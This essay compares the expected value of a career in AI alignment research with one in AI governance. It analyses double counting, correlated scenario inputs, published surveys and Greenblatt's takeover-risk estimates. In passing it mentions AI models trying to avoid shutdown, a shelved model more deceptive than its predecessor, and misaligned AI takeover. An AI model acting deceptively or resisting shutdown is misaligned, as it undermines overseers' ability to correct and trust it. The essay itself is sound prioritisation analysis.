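Correlation doesn't always move the central estimate. In *Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation*, Barker, Fewster and colleagues modelled a hypothetical treatment with no, partial and perfect correlation between inputs. The extra cost for each extra unit of health was similar in all three, but confidence in the decision was highest when the model ignored correlation. Correlation probably affects alignment estimates more because they are entirely products of factors, each of which varies twentyfold or thirtyfold between scenarios.

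The student doesn't need special software to use a joint distribution. She can pick a level of difficulty, use the importance, tractability and headcount that go with it, and multiply. Three scenarios may still be too few, because the factors can be correlated within one of them. Suppose the hard scenario consists of two equally likely cases. In one, alignment is solvable, with an importance of 0.5, a tractability of 0.02 and 50 relevant researchers. In the other it is hopeless, with an importance of 0.7, a tractability of zero and about 21 relevant researchers. The hard scenario's averages are unchanged, but a directed newcomer's value within it falls from 200 to 100 in a million.

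### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's influential *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows the effect of simulating uncertainty about AI risk with independent inputs. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Each gave a probability for each of six steps that, in a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI system to cause a catastrophe. Bates then created 5,000 artificial estimates by picking a respondent at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The headline result was a risk of about 1.6 per cent, far below what most respondents believed.

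Commenters objected that a person's answers tend to be correlated. One gave the example of Aida, who assigns 10 per cent to each of the six steps, and Bjorn, who assigns 99 per cent to each. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94 per cent, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47 per cent. Choosing Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random for each step lowers the mean to 2.6 per cent. Most of the resulting sets combine some of Aida's answers with some of Bjorn's, though the two probably disagree because they have different overall views of AI.

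Bates acknowledged in the essay that the method handles correlated inputs badly, and measured the resulting error in reply to comments. The mean risk was 17.3 per cent when each respondent's six answers were kept together, but 9.65 per cent when answers were mixed across respondents. The survey answers rise and fall together, so treating them as independent makes the result too low. Bates considered an error of that size tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. It is still nearly a factor of two, and in the opposite direction to the error in the alignment example.

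Another commenter pointed out that finding the mean did not require simulations. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products approaches the product of the means, which was 9.74 per cent for this survey. Simulating the three factors of an alignment estimate would be just as pointless if the student drew each one separately, because after enough draws her mean would again be close to 430 in a million.

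The rest of the drop, from 9.65 to 1.6 per cent, came from the choice of average. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds. Some forecasters prefer it for combining several people's opinions on one question, but it doesn't give the right overall probability across different possible worlds. If the risk is 1 per cent in one world and 50 per cent in another, and the two are equally likely, the overall risk is 25.5 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent. The student should combine her scenarios using the ordinary mean, weighted by probability.

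Another objection is that the same risk can be divided into scenarios in more than one way. A 10 per cent risk could mean an even chance of living in a world with a 1 per cent risk or one with a 19 per cent risk. It could also mean a 10 per cent chance of near-certain disaster and a 90 per cent chance of near-certain safety. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, and which one is useful depends on what people can change. Suppose alignment fails mainly in worlds where companies without safety teams can build powerful AI. Someone who treated those worlds as a fixed "hard" scenario could conclude that little would help, even though policy could make them less likely. The student should therefore define her scenarios by facts that the work under consideration can't change, such as how much research a solution requires.

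### Estimating the change in the chance of success directly

Since the three factors cause so much trouble, she could drop them. Moorhouse suggests estimating the value of solving the problem and the chance that extra work makes the difference, using neglectedness and tractability only as informal guides to that chance. On this approach, it is a good sign if someone can think of a promising line of work and explain why others would ignore it.

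A direct estimate suits problems that people solve all at once, because the ratios for importance and tractability behave oddly for such problems. If "per cent solved" measures progress through the necessary work, importance is zero until the final step, which has all the value. If it measures the share of the value achieved, tractability is zero until the final step. Moorhouse notes that redefining the problem as raising the chance of a solution avoids both results, which is already close to a direct estimate.

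Direct estimation is also better for large changes. Suppose a funder could add 30 directed researchers to the field in the example. Multiplying the 96 in a million by 30 gives a risk reduction of 0.29 percentage points, while calculating the whole change under logarithmic returns gives 0.23. The first figure is too high because 30 people would double the relevant field in the hard scenario, and later recruits add less than the first.

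But a single person's effect is hard to guess directly. Few people can intuitively tell 20 in a million from 200 in a million, a tenfold difference that is about as large as many of the errors in this section. A direct guess can also hide the double counting. If the student imagines the hard scenario when she thinks about the stakes and a more hopeful one when she thinks about her own contribution, she will make the original mistake and have no separate factors to check.

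A bigger change within one scenario is easier to judge. In the hard scenario, the student can ask whether doubling the relevant field from 30 people to 60 would lower the risk from 60 per cent to about 59.6 per cent, as the example's numbers imply. If she thinks the extra 30 people could bring the risk down to 55 per cent, her tractability figure should be about 0.13 instead of 0.01. If she can't think of anything they could do that might work, the figure should be closer to zero.

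## Comparing alignment research with governance under the same difficulty beliefs

So far the student has a scenario-by-scenario estimate only for alignment research. To compare it with governance, she needs the same kind of estimate for governance, using the same probabilities for the easy, middle and hard scenarios. The value of governance also changes as alignment gets harder, but for different reasons.

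### What alignment difficulty does to governance

If alignment is hard, researchers need time, and governance is the main way to give it to them. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that developers must learn to make each generation of AI safe before they build it, and will fail if they run out of time at any stage. Racing leaves less time for this work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability before new ones replace them. Slowing development and enforcing safety standards therefore matter more when researchers have more left to learn.

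If alignment is easy, more of the remaining danger comes from what people do with AI. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that present methods will probably be enough for alignment, then lists the problems that would remain, including bioterrorism, economic pressures that leave people without power, and the chance that one person rules permanently.

Suppose such risks come to 5 percentage points however hard alignment is. In the easy scenario, where misalignment accounts for 2 points, they make up 71 per cent of the total. In the hard scenario, where misalignment accounts for 60 points, they make up 8 per cent. Their share depends on alignment difficulty, but their size doesn't, so the student shouldn't raise her estimate of misuse just because she has become more optimistic about alignment. (She might have a separate reason to raise it, since a would-be dictator can do more with an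 AI system that reliably follows orders.)

Misalignment could cause a catastrophe even if alignment is easy. Chris Olah's range of difficulties includes a world where aligning AI is about as hard as building the steam engine, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic doesn't expect developers to fail in that world. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees. A developer might know how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but skip the work because it takes time and a competitor is close behind. Or the methods might need small fixes for the final system that nobody would get the chance to make. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. One commenter on the essay thinks that optimists often ask whether people *could* solve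 alignment, while pessimists ask whether they *will*. Much of governance is about making sure that people who could solve alignment actually do.

### Reaching governance from opposite beliefs

In June 2024, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated this under sammyboiz's post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*. (EAs are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.) The post argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, which brings dangerous systems closer. It adds that outsiders can't work on the most advanced models because only the leading companies have them, and that a company in a race might ignore a safeguard that takes time and money. It recommends campaigning for a pause, a slowdown or an international treaty.

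Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, agreed, partly because she thought alignment had turned out harder than people expected. Matthew Barnett asked what the evidence for that was. He said the language models of 2024 could reason and make simple plans, yet they generally did what people wanted and didn't try to avoid being shut down, contrary to what older arguments would have led people to expect. He thought alignment looked much easier than it had in 2015. Siebe Rozendal replied that those models could barely pursue goals, so the older arguments didn't apply to them. Barnett's evidence is also out of date, because OpenAI has since shelved a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor.

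Karthik Tadepalli then pointed out that this dispute didn't affect the post's conclusion, because people could put governance first whether they think alignment is hard or think it will happen by default. Barnett replied that difficulty still changes which governance work matters. If alignment is very hard, governance should help ensure that someone solves it, for instance by creating ways to delay AI when nobody can be reasonably confident that a system is aligned. If alignment is very easy, it is probably more important to stop rogue actors from misusing AI or to prevent a catastrophic war. Tadepalli accepted this.

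Tadepalli was right that alignment research can have little value if alignment is very easy or very hard. But this doesn't make governance better in those cases, since governance is also valuable only if there is a risk to reduce and a way to reduce it. Barnett's reply also implies that governance workers have their own relevance weights. For example, someone who spends a career on a treaty to halt AI development will have achieved little if alignment turns out to be easy, while working only on misuse will do little about the main danger if alignment turns out to be hard.

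David Manheim has argued that governance matters however hard alignment is, although its task changes. He describes three cases:

- **Alignment by default:** ordinary training produces systems whose goals are close enough to human values. Governance then means getting people and AI systems to cooperate under rules that all of them understand.
- **Prosaic alignment:** researchers can develop methods that work, but some developers may not use them. Governance has to make sure that every early advanced system goes through those methods, which requires standards and monitoring beforehand.
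- **Provable alignment:** only systems with a proof of safety are safe, and nobody can yet produce such a proof. Governance has to prevent almost all attempts to build advanced AI, perhaps by limiting computing power.

Manheim expects governance to become less useful during the transition to advanced AI if alignment is harder or the transition is faster, so more of the work has to happen before it. He concedes that most governance efforts suit slower transitions and easier alignment, and that some could otherwise be irrelevant or harmful. But he thinks some measures would help in every case, such as monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power and improving AI companies' computer security.

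Manheim treats the difficulty of alignment as separate from the speed of the transition. A commenter doubted this, since many pessimists expect alignment to be hard precisely because AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and existing safeguards will fail. Manheim agreed that hard alignment and a fast transition often go together but thought one could occur without the other. If they do go together, governments will have the least time to respond when alignment is hard, so the student should also lower the estimated tractability of governance in that scenario.

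### Adding governance to the example

These figures are invented, like those for alignment. Governance is most tractable in the middle scenario, where working methods exist and rules can make companies use them. It is half as tractable in the easy scenario, because most companies would do what is needed anyway. It is also half as tractable in the hard scenario, because governments might have to hold back AI for many years. Importance is still the risk from misaligned AI. The last row shows, in millionths, how much one extra person in governance lowers the chance of catastrophe.

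| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Importance | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.266 |
| Tractability of governance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nominal headcount | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Value of one extra person | 2 | 40 | 60 | 35 |

One more person in governance lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 35 in a million. Under the same probabilities, a directed newcomer to alignment research lowers it by 96 in a million, and an average one by 19. For the student, alignment is therefore worth 2.8 times as much as governance if she would be a directed newcomer, and 0.56 times as much if she would be an average one.

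Multiplying the means instead gives 430 in a million for alignment and 37 in a million for governance, so alignment comes out about 12 times higher. The shortcut hardly affects the governance estimate, because governance's headcount is constant and its tractability is the same in the easy and hard scenarios. Nearly all of the error is in the alignment estimate, so using the same method for both fields doesn't make the comparison fair.

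### Testing the ranking

The next table repeats the calculation for a more optimistic and a more pessimistic set of probabilities. The last column is for a student who isn't sure whether she would be a directed or an average newcomer. It gives the chance of being directed at which the two fields are equally valuable to her.

| Probabilities (easy, middle, hard) | Directed alignment newcomer compared with governance | Average alignment newcomer compared with governance | Chance of being directed at which the fields are equal |
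|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.5 times | 0.84 times | 9 per cent |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.8 times | 0.56 times | 20 per cent |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3.0 times | 0.35 times | 24 per cent |

In every row, alignment research is worth more than governance for a directed newcomer and less for an average one. The ranking in this example therefore depends on the newcomer's relevance, and the probabilities change only the size of the gap. Pessimism increases the value of both directed alignment research and governance, but barely changes the value of average alignment research. A pessimist therefore needs more confidence in her own relevance than an optimist before she chooses alignment.

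The ranking also stays the same under some changes to the tractability of governance. If that tractability falls from 0.05 to 0.01 in the hard scenario, as might follow from the commenter's argument to Manheim, a directed alignment newcomer is worth 4.8 times as much as a governance worker, and an average newcomer 0.96 times as much. If it rises to 0.1, the figures are 1.8 and 0.37.

The ranking is less secure if a directed newcomer commits to research suited to the hard scenario. Her value is then 63 in a million, still 1.8 times a governance worker's. But if tractability in the hard scenario is 0.001, her value falls to 9 in a million, about a quarter of a governance worker's.

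### Adjusting both headcounts

So far we have considered whether the student would be directed or average in alignment, but have assumed that she would be average in governance. With the invented governance weight of 0.3 from the earlier unit check, the effective headcount is 150, and a directed newcomer to governance is worth 115 in a million.

| Newcomer to alignment | Newcomer to governance | Value in alignment divided by value in governance |
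|---|---|---|
| Directed | Average | 2.8 |
| Directed | Directed | 0.84 |
| Average | Average | 0.56 |
| Average | Directed | 0.17 |

The student can use the 2.8 figure only if she has reason to expect her work to be unusually relevant in alignment but not in governance. If it would be unusually relevant in both, governance is slightly better.

Alignment researchers may find it easier to discount other alignment researchers than governance workers, whose work they know less well. But governance has internal critics too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, for example, argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in governance research. Anyone who agrees should lower their count of governance workers as well.

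The governance weight probably also depends on difficulty, as Barnett's reply implies. Suppose that only a tenth of present governance work would help in the hard scenario, while the weight stays at 0.3 in the other two. A directed newcomer to governance is then worth 235 in a million, more than twice as much as a directed newcomer to alignment. Most of her value comes from the hard scenario, as it did for the directed alignment researcher.

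### Counting the same risks

Governance covers more than misalignment. Dafoe (2022) motivates the field with four clusters of extreme risk, one of which is inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism. *Alignment is not all you need* describes how the first group to get advanced AI could gain permanent military or political dominance, and how people could lose their bargaining power once AI produces all wealth. A safe and obedient system wouldn't solve either problem.

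The comparison can include these risks, but not for governance alone. Suppose the student adds the 5 points of other risk to the governance side and assumes that governance reduces them as easily as it reduces misalignment risk. The estimated value of one extra person then rises from 35 to 42 in a million. But the count of 500 may leave out people who already work on those risks, such as biosecurity specialists. If there are 200 of them, the headcount is 700 and the value falls to 30 in a million, below the original 35.

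A student comparing the two also has to ask how alignment research affects the extra risks. Training methods that make a model follow its developer's intentions can help it refuse a terrorist's request, but they can also help whoever controls the model to seize power. Governance can have mixed effects too. Carlsmith worries that many international schemes for restraining AI would concentrate power and centralise development. If the student counts concentration of power as a risk that governance reduces, she should subtract whatever governance adds to it.

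She can leave the other risks out of both estimates if she only wants to know which field does more to prevent catastrophe from misaligned AI, but they need to be included in both if she wants to know where she would do the most good overall.

This affects the agreement that Tadepalli noticed. In the easy scenario, with only misalignment counted, even an average alignment researcher is worth 10 in a million and a governance worker only 2. Governance catches up only if it can also reduce 8 percentage points of other risk. So the argument that easy alignment favours governance depends on misuse, war and concentration of power being fairly large risks. The student needs evidence for that unrelated to alignment.

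### How governance changes the value of research

The example assumes that neither field affects the other, although governance can give alignment research more time and determine whether anyone uses the results.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argue for buying time. A year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year, including the best ones, whom they think may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. An extra year at the end is especially useful because the field will be larger and will understand the problem better. AI assistants might also make that year 5 to 10 times as productive as a year today.

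Suppose the field of 600 in the example has ten years to work. One person who joins for the whole period adds ten person-years, which the field produces in six days. A governance worker whose career delays dangerous AI by six days therefore does as much for alignment research as one average researcher. To match a directed researcher, she needs to delay it by about a month.

One person may find it hard to achieve a delay of even six days. In a forum discussion of buying time, a commenter guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Persuading one of the 30,000 to stop slows progress by a much smaller fraction than joining the 300 could add to alignment research. The commenter concluded that a person should choose buying time only if they would be about 100 times better at it than at alignment research. But a law or treaty can slow all 30,000 at once,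 so the comparison depends on how likely the person is to influence a law or treaty.

Delay also leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes for longer. Carlsmith considers a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year from catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and supposes that safe superintelligence would end it. A year's delay then has to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the student's example, an eleventh year of ordinary research lowers it by about 0.11 points, just above that threshold. If AI assistants make that year as productive as five ordinary ones, it lowers the risk by 0.47 points. Carlsmith expects delay to be worthwhile for at least the first few years, because each should easily lower the risk from AI by more than the threshold.

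The benefit of buying time depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company with a limit on its monthly risk of catastrophe. Without protection, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times to meet the limit. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is unproductive, the danger after the delay is nearly the same as before, which is a reason not to build the system at all rather than to delay it.

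Governance also affects whether companies adopt what researchers find. Larsen and colleagues considered a set of proposed alignment methods and estimated that, if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, there was about a 20 per cent chance it would use any given one. If researchers also have a 50 per cent chance of finding a method that works, the chance that they find one and the developer uses it is 10 per cent. Raising the chance of discovery by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to this, while raising the chance of adoption by one point adds 0.5. If a law raised the chance of adoption to 80 per cent, each extra point of discovery would add 0.8 points, making research four times as valuable.

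The student counts the same reduction in risk twice if her tractability figure for alignment assumes that developers will adopt whatever researchers discover, and her figure for governance includes the benefit of making them adopt it. The alignment figure should instead use the chance of adoption she expects.

Better governance can also make research less valuable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that race faster when safety work becomes more productive. When each unit of safety effort achieves 25 per cent more, the risk falls from 75 to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if the companies did not speed up. Under a common rule that slows all of them, the same improvement lowers the risk from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent, which is a reduction of 0.9 points instead of 9. Research is much less important under the rule because there is less risk to remove,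 although it is slightly more tractable, since the improvement removes about 15 per cent of the risk instead of 12.

These results come from a model with assumed inputs, so the exact figures don't apply to real companies. But they show why the student can't add a fixed bonus for the interaction between the fields. Alignment research becomes more valuable when rules get companies to adopt it, and less valuable when rules remove most of the danger by themselves.

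### When a mixed portfolio follows

The averages over the three scenarios already account for uncertainty about alignment difficulty, so that uncertainty is not in itself a reason to support both fields. A person who can give one career or a small donation does the most expected good by choosing the field with the higher average.

A large funder has to consider diminishing returns. If all its recruits would be directed newcomers to alignment but average in governance, the first 135 or so should go to alignment. By then, one more person there is worth about as much as one more in governance, and the funder should begin to split. With 300 such recruits, about 195 would go to alignment and 105 to governance. If all 300 would be average in both fields, every one of them should go to governance. (These figures leave out any effect of one field on the other.)

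Because people differ, the result can also be a mixture even if each person chooses only one field. Larsen and colleagues advise researchers with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in alignment and most others to buy time. They recommended that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from the 20 per cent they thought were doing so. Their advice resembles the split between directed and average newcomers in the example, but it assumes that alignment is hard and that current methods probably won't work. They also count some technical work as buying time, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people who switched would still count as technical researchers.

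There is a further reason to support both fields when each lacks something the other provides. *Quick thoughts on A.I. governance* describes the shortage of time and the lack of any way to implement alignment progress as governance problems, and treats this as a reason to work on governance first. But more time and adoption rules help with alignment only if somebody is producing research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports significant effort to restrain AI development. He rejects the idea that people worried about safety should abandon technical work to pursue restraint, even if they expect alignment to be difficult.

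Governance policies also affect how much alignment research can be done. A treaty that bans all work on advanced AI would gain time but stop much of the alignment research that could use it. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that let researchers keep studying advanced systems and that specify what a developer must show before building the next one. Someone who thinks such research is hopeless or too dangerous could reasonably prefer the complete ban, but would need another use for the time, such as finding ways to enhance human researchers' abilities.

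## Checking published estimates for double counting

The graduate student could take some of her numbers from published estimates, but few of these specify the assumed difficulty of alignment. Before she uses one, she has to work out where an assumption about difficulty affects the estimate and whether that difficulty has been counted more than once.

### What a career in AI safety is worth

Someone choosing between AI safety and an ordinary academic career posted a table on an online forum estimating the value of safety work under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. The author deliberately used slow forecasts, with about a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years and 50 per cent within fifty. The author wanted to see how far their opinions would have to shift before a safety career stopped looking worthwhile.

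The work looked extremely valuable unless a person was confident that the field would be well staffed, that its research was very unlikely to help, and that humanity would probably soon go extinct anyway.

The central step was to assume that the alignment community had a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in worlds where AI would otherwise be misaligned, then divide that chance by the expected number of people in the field. With 1,000 people, a number chosen for illustration, each would account for 0.01 percentage points, or 100 in a million.

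Alignment difficulty affects the chance that AI is misaligned by default, the 10 per cent success rate, and possibly the headcount. The first two are consistent because the 10 per cent applies only to worlds where AI would be misaligned, so the estimate doesn't combine the risk of a hard world with the success rate of an easy one. The headcount is also consistent with them, because the table describes a random member of the field, who is an average newcomer.

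The author chose the average researcher over the median one because a few people may do most of the important work. If 10 of 1,000 researchers did half of that work, each of the other 990 would contribute only about half the average. A commenter replied that people can often guess how their contribution will compare with others'. Someone with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has better prospects than someone without, and the author revised the text to allow for this.

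The real mistake was dividing the chance of success evenly among the people in the field. Another commenter pointed out that 500 people surely have more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people have, so the thousandth person adds less than the average. The commenter would instead spread the chance of success over doublings of the field's cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, and expected results similar to the author's or a bit smaller if each doubling removed 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk. At those rates, one average person in a field of 1,000 with 90 per cent of the risk remaining is worth between 65 and 130 in a million.

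The author accepted the point and added a correction, with each new researcher contributing less than the last on an exponentially falling curve. Users set the rate of decline by estimating the chance of success if the community were half its size. If that chance would be 7 per cent instead of 10, the next researcher adds about 38 in a million under the exponential curve and 43 in a million under logarithmic returns. The uncorrected figure of 100 in a million is more than double either estimate.

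The two curves agree closely at 1,000 people but not at 2,000, where one more person is worth 7 in a million on the exponential curve and 22 in a million on the logarithmic one. With these inputs, the exponential curve also caps research's chance of success at about 12 per cent, however many people join. A user who only answered a question about halving the field could make this strong claim about alignment difficulty without noticing.

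Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down such a curve. Someone might think that Chris Olah is 100 times better than every other safety researcher and still couldn't solve alignment alone, though a whole organisation might. A hundredfold increase in talent is fewer than seven doublings, so if each doubling adds very little, a logarithmic curve predicts that the increase would probably fail to solve alignment. That person might expect it to succeed if the new people were well organised. But one career adds only one person, so the next recruit could be worth very little even if the full increase would succeed.

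The correction doesn't threaten the author's conclusion, because the stakes are so large. Multiplying 38 in a million by the author's 20 per cent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and by an invented 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned by default, gives 1.5 in a million. If the disaster is extinction, that equates to saving about 12,000 people alive today, before counting future generations, which is more than all but a few academic careers achieve.

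The student can't use the same table to choose alignment over governance. Governance also protects the long-term future, so the enormous value of that future multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. A commenter made this point about AI policy and biosecurity, and the author agreed that the table wasn't meant to compare them. Between alignment and governance, a correction by a factor of two and a half could easily reverse the ranking.

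Safety research might also do harm. A commenter suggested that it could give decision-makers a false sense of security or spread dangerous ideas, and the author softened a claim that these harms were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. A false sense of security does the most damage if alignment is hard, so the 10 per cent should be net of the chance that research causes a disaster it was meant to prevent.

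### What 59 people at a summit wanted

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for prominent people in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

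Despite their worry, only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical AI safety research when they could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields to receive significantly more resources. It came tenth, behind advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents gave work on misaligned AI takeover an average of −0.14, compared with +0.78 for work to stop people from using AI to seize power.

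The −0.14 is a small effect, equal to what the organisers would have found if eight people had answered "less" and the other 51 had chosen the midpoint. It is also an average of two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had given them widely read memos promoting work on human takeover. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many had probably answered before reading them. Another critic named several schools of thought that the summit might have under-represented, and objected to averaging leading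 thinkers' answers with everyone else's at a large gathering.

The question about resources was ambiguous too. It asked whether the community should direct more or less to each area "on the current margin". Some respondents may have assumed that total resources could grow and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total, in which more for one area means less for another. One wrote that all the areas deserved much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A reader who took those answers as a measure of importance and multiplied them by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice.

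The 25 per cent isn't a measure of importance for alignment research either. It covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. But even if every respondent had given a 25 per cent risk from misaligned AI alone, they could have had very different reasons for not choosing technical research. The three invented respondents in the next table all think the field has 600 people, but they disagree about how many do relevant work. The last two columns show how much one more researcher lowers the risk, in millionths.

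| How research goes | Tractability | Effective headcount | Directed newcomer | Average newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly, in a crowded field | 0.12 | 600 | 50 | 50 |
| Moderately | 0.06 | 300 | 50 | 25 |
| Slowly, in a neglected field | 0.02 | 100 | 50 | 8 |

If each of them thinks one more person in governance is worth 80 in a million, all three will choose governance. They still disagree about almost everything that matters to the student. The one in the top row thinks any competent recruit to alignment is worth 50, while the one in the bottom row thinks only the right recruit is worth that much.

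Other beliefs lead to the same answer. Someone might think that good alignment methods already exist but companies won't adopt them without pressure, or that alignment is so hard that only a long delay could help. A person could also value technical research highly but doubt that more resources would produce much of it, since memos from the summit broadly agreed that talent, not funding, holds the field back.

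The split over timelines also has several possible explanations. If AGI is close, researchers will do less work before it arrives, which makes each additional year of research more valuable. People who expect it later may be counting on a larger field, or on AI systems that do alignment research. The published answers don't show which of these beliefs respondents held, because the survey had no questions about tractability, relevant headcount or alignment difficulty.

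The survey is therefore evidence that this group wanted the next resources to go mainly to work with governments, companies and the public, but not that alignment is easy or that technical research is overcrowded. The student shouldn't use it to adjust her probabilities for the difficulty scenarios.

*Expert Survey* (2025) defines the margin more carefully. It asked experts to rate the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security, then ranked the areas by multiplying the two ratings. It defined both terms so that the product would reflect the severe harms that $10 million of funding could be expected to prevent. Because the sum is fixed, the effect of crowding belongs in tractability, and there is no need to multiply by neglectedness as well. The ranking applies only to budgets of about that size, and the survey separately lists important areas with low tractability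 for funders who have much more to spend. Each expert's view of difficulty can still affect both ratings, so analysts should multiply them for each expert before averaging, as the student does for each scenario.

### From a change of policy to one more advocate

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the summit survey's result as a sign that people in AI safety put advocacy and policy first. A reader who treats the survey and the essay as independent support for advocacy counts the survey twice.

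The essay argues that governments could remove much of the risk from AI by enforcing precautions experts already know about, but that they don't because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Its author, who runs a think tank that holds such conversations, advises readers to discount the argument for that reason.

The essay's headcount comes from a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of CAIP, an AI policy group in Washington. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance in the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. One more full-time person would increase advocacy effort by 1.8 per cent and governance research effort by 0.5 per cent.

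None of the 202.5 are alignment researchers, so the ratio doesn't measure whether alignment is more crowded than advocacy. Dividing McAleese's 600 technical researchers by the 55.75 advocates would give almost 11 to one, but the comparison would be mismatched because only the advocate count is limited to the United States.

The ratio doesn't show that governance has too few advocates, either. Under logarithmic returns, a fixed number of people do the most good when the size of each group is proportional to its importance times its tractability. The present split would be ideal if that product were 3.6 times as high for research as for advocacy. The essay's preferred ratio is one to one, or perhaps three advocates for each researcher. That implies the product is at least as high for advocacy as for research, and perhaps three times as high, so the essay's case rests on tractability.

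The evidence on how much a few conversations can achieve is mixed. The essay reports that one person working for the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to sign a public statement and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. It also cites Broockman and Kalla's finding that ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people. If so, the first few conversations may achieve almost nothing without later ones, and returns could increase at first instead of following a logarithmic curve.

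Rising awareness isn't all due to advocates. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. The essay concedes that Mythos, an AI model with striking abilities in computer security, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil-society groups combined. Crediting advocates with the whole trend would overstate how much the next advocate can add.

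Alignment difficulty affects the essay's argument in two opposite ways. The claim that "we already know enough to act" depends on known precautions removing much of the near-term risk. When a commenter questioned whether they would, the author replied that the claim didn't extend to superintelligence, and that applying the precautions would show whether they were enough. The essay also says that if aligning a superintelligence is very hard, political will matters even more, because it gives people more time.

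Both arguments can be right, but they apply in different scenarios, so the student can't add the two benefits together at full strength.

The essay also relies on Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of what political will could achieve. In his Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement that slows development. According to the essay, Greenblatt first put the risk under Plan A at about 7 per cent, which would require a nearly ideal version of the plan, and later raised it to about 19 per cent.

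The revision lowers the estimated benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A, from 38 percentage points to 26. It also raises the estimated risk that remains for alignment research to reduce under an agreement, from 7 points to 19.

One more advocate can only change the probability that governments adopt Plan A, and probably by very little, so neither 38 nor 26 points is the value of that advocate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 advocates are working towards Plan A and that doubling their number would raise its chance from 10 to 12 per cent. Under logarithmic returns, one more advocate raises the chance by about 0.03 percentage points. This lowers the risk of takeover by 75 in a million if adopting Plan A lowers that risk by 26 percentage points. Dividing the 26 points equally among the 100 advocates gives 2,600 in a million for each, which is about 35 times too much.

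If doubling the number of advocates would raise the chance only from 10 to 10.2 per cent, one more is worth 7.5 in a million. This step from advocates to policy matters more than Greenblatt's revision, yet the essay gives no figure for it. (Advocates don't have to win the whole of Plan A to achieve something. The essay notes that each smaller improvement in policy also lowers the risk, and the student could estimate the steps separately.)

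Advocacy alone wouldn't produce the 26 points either. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for Plan A that Greenblatt worked on, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the United States and China inspecting each other's data centres, holding AI at about the level of the most capable humans, and then planning to use those systems for about ten years to work on alignment and other problems. If the student credits the full reduction to governance, she can't also credit alignment researchers with what they discover during those years.

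People who think alignment is harder than the scenario assumes also value the plan less. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 per cent if the major companies continued research roughly as they do now, and thought regulation that let them continue would barely help. If Plan A lowered this commenter's estimate to 95 per cent, it would be worth 3 percentage points instead of 26. Another commenter, who wanted a much longer delay and time to enhance human intelligence, guessed that the underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is.

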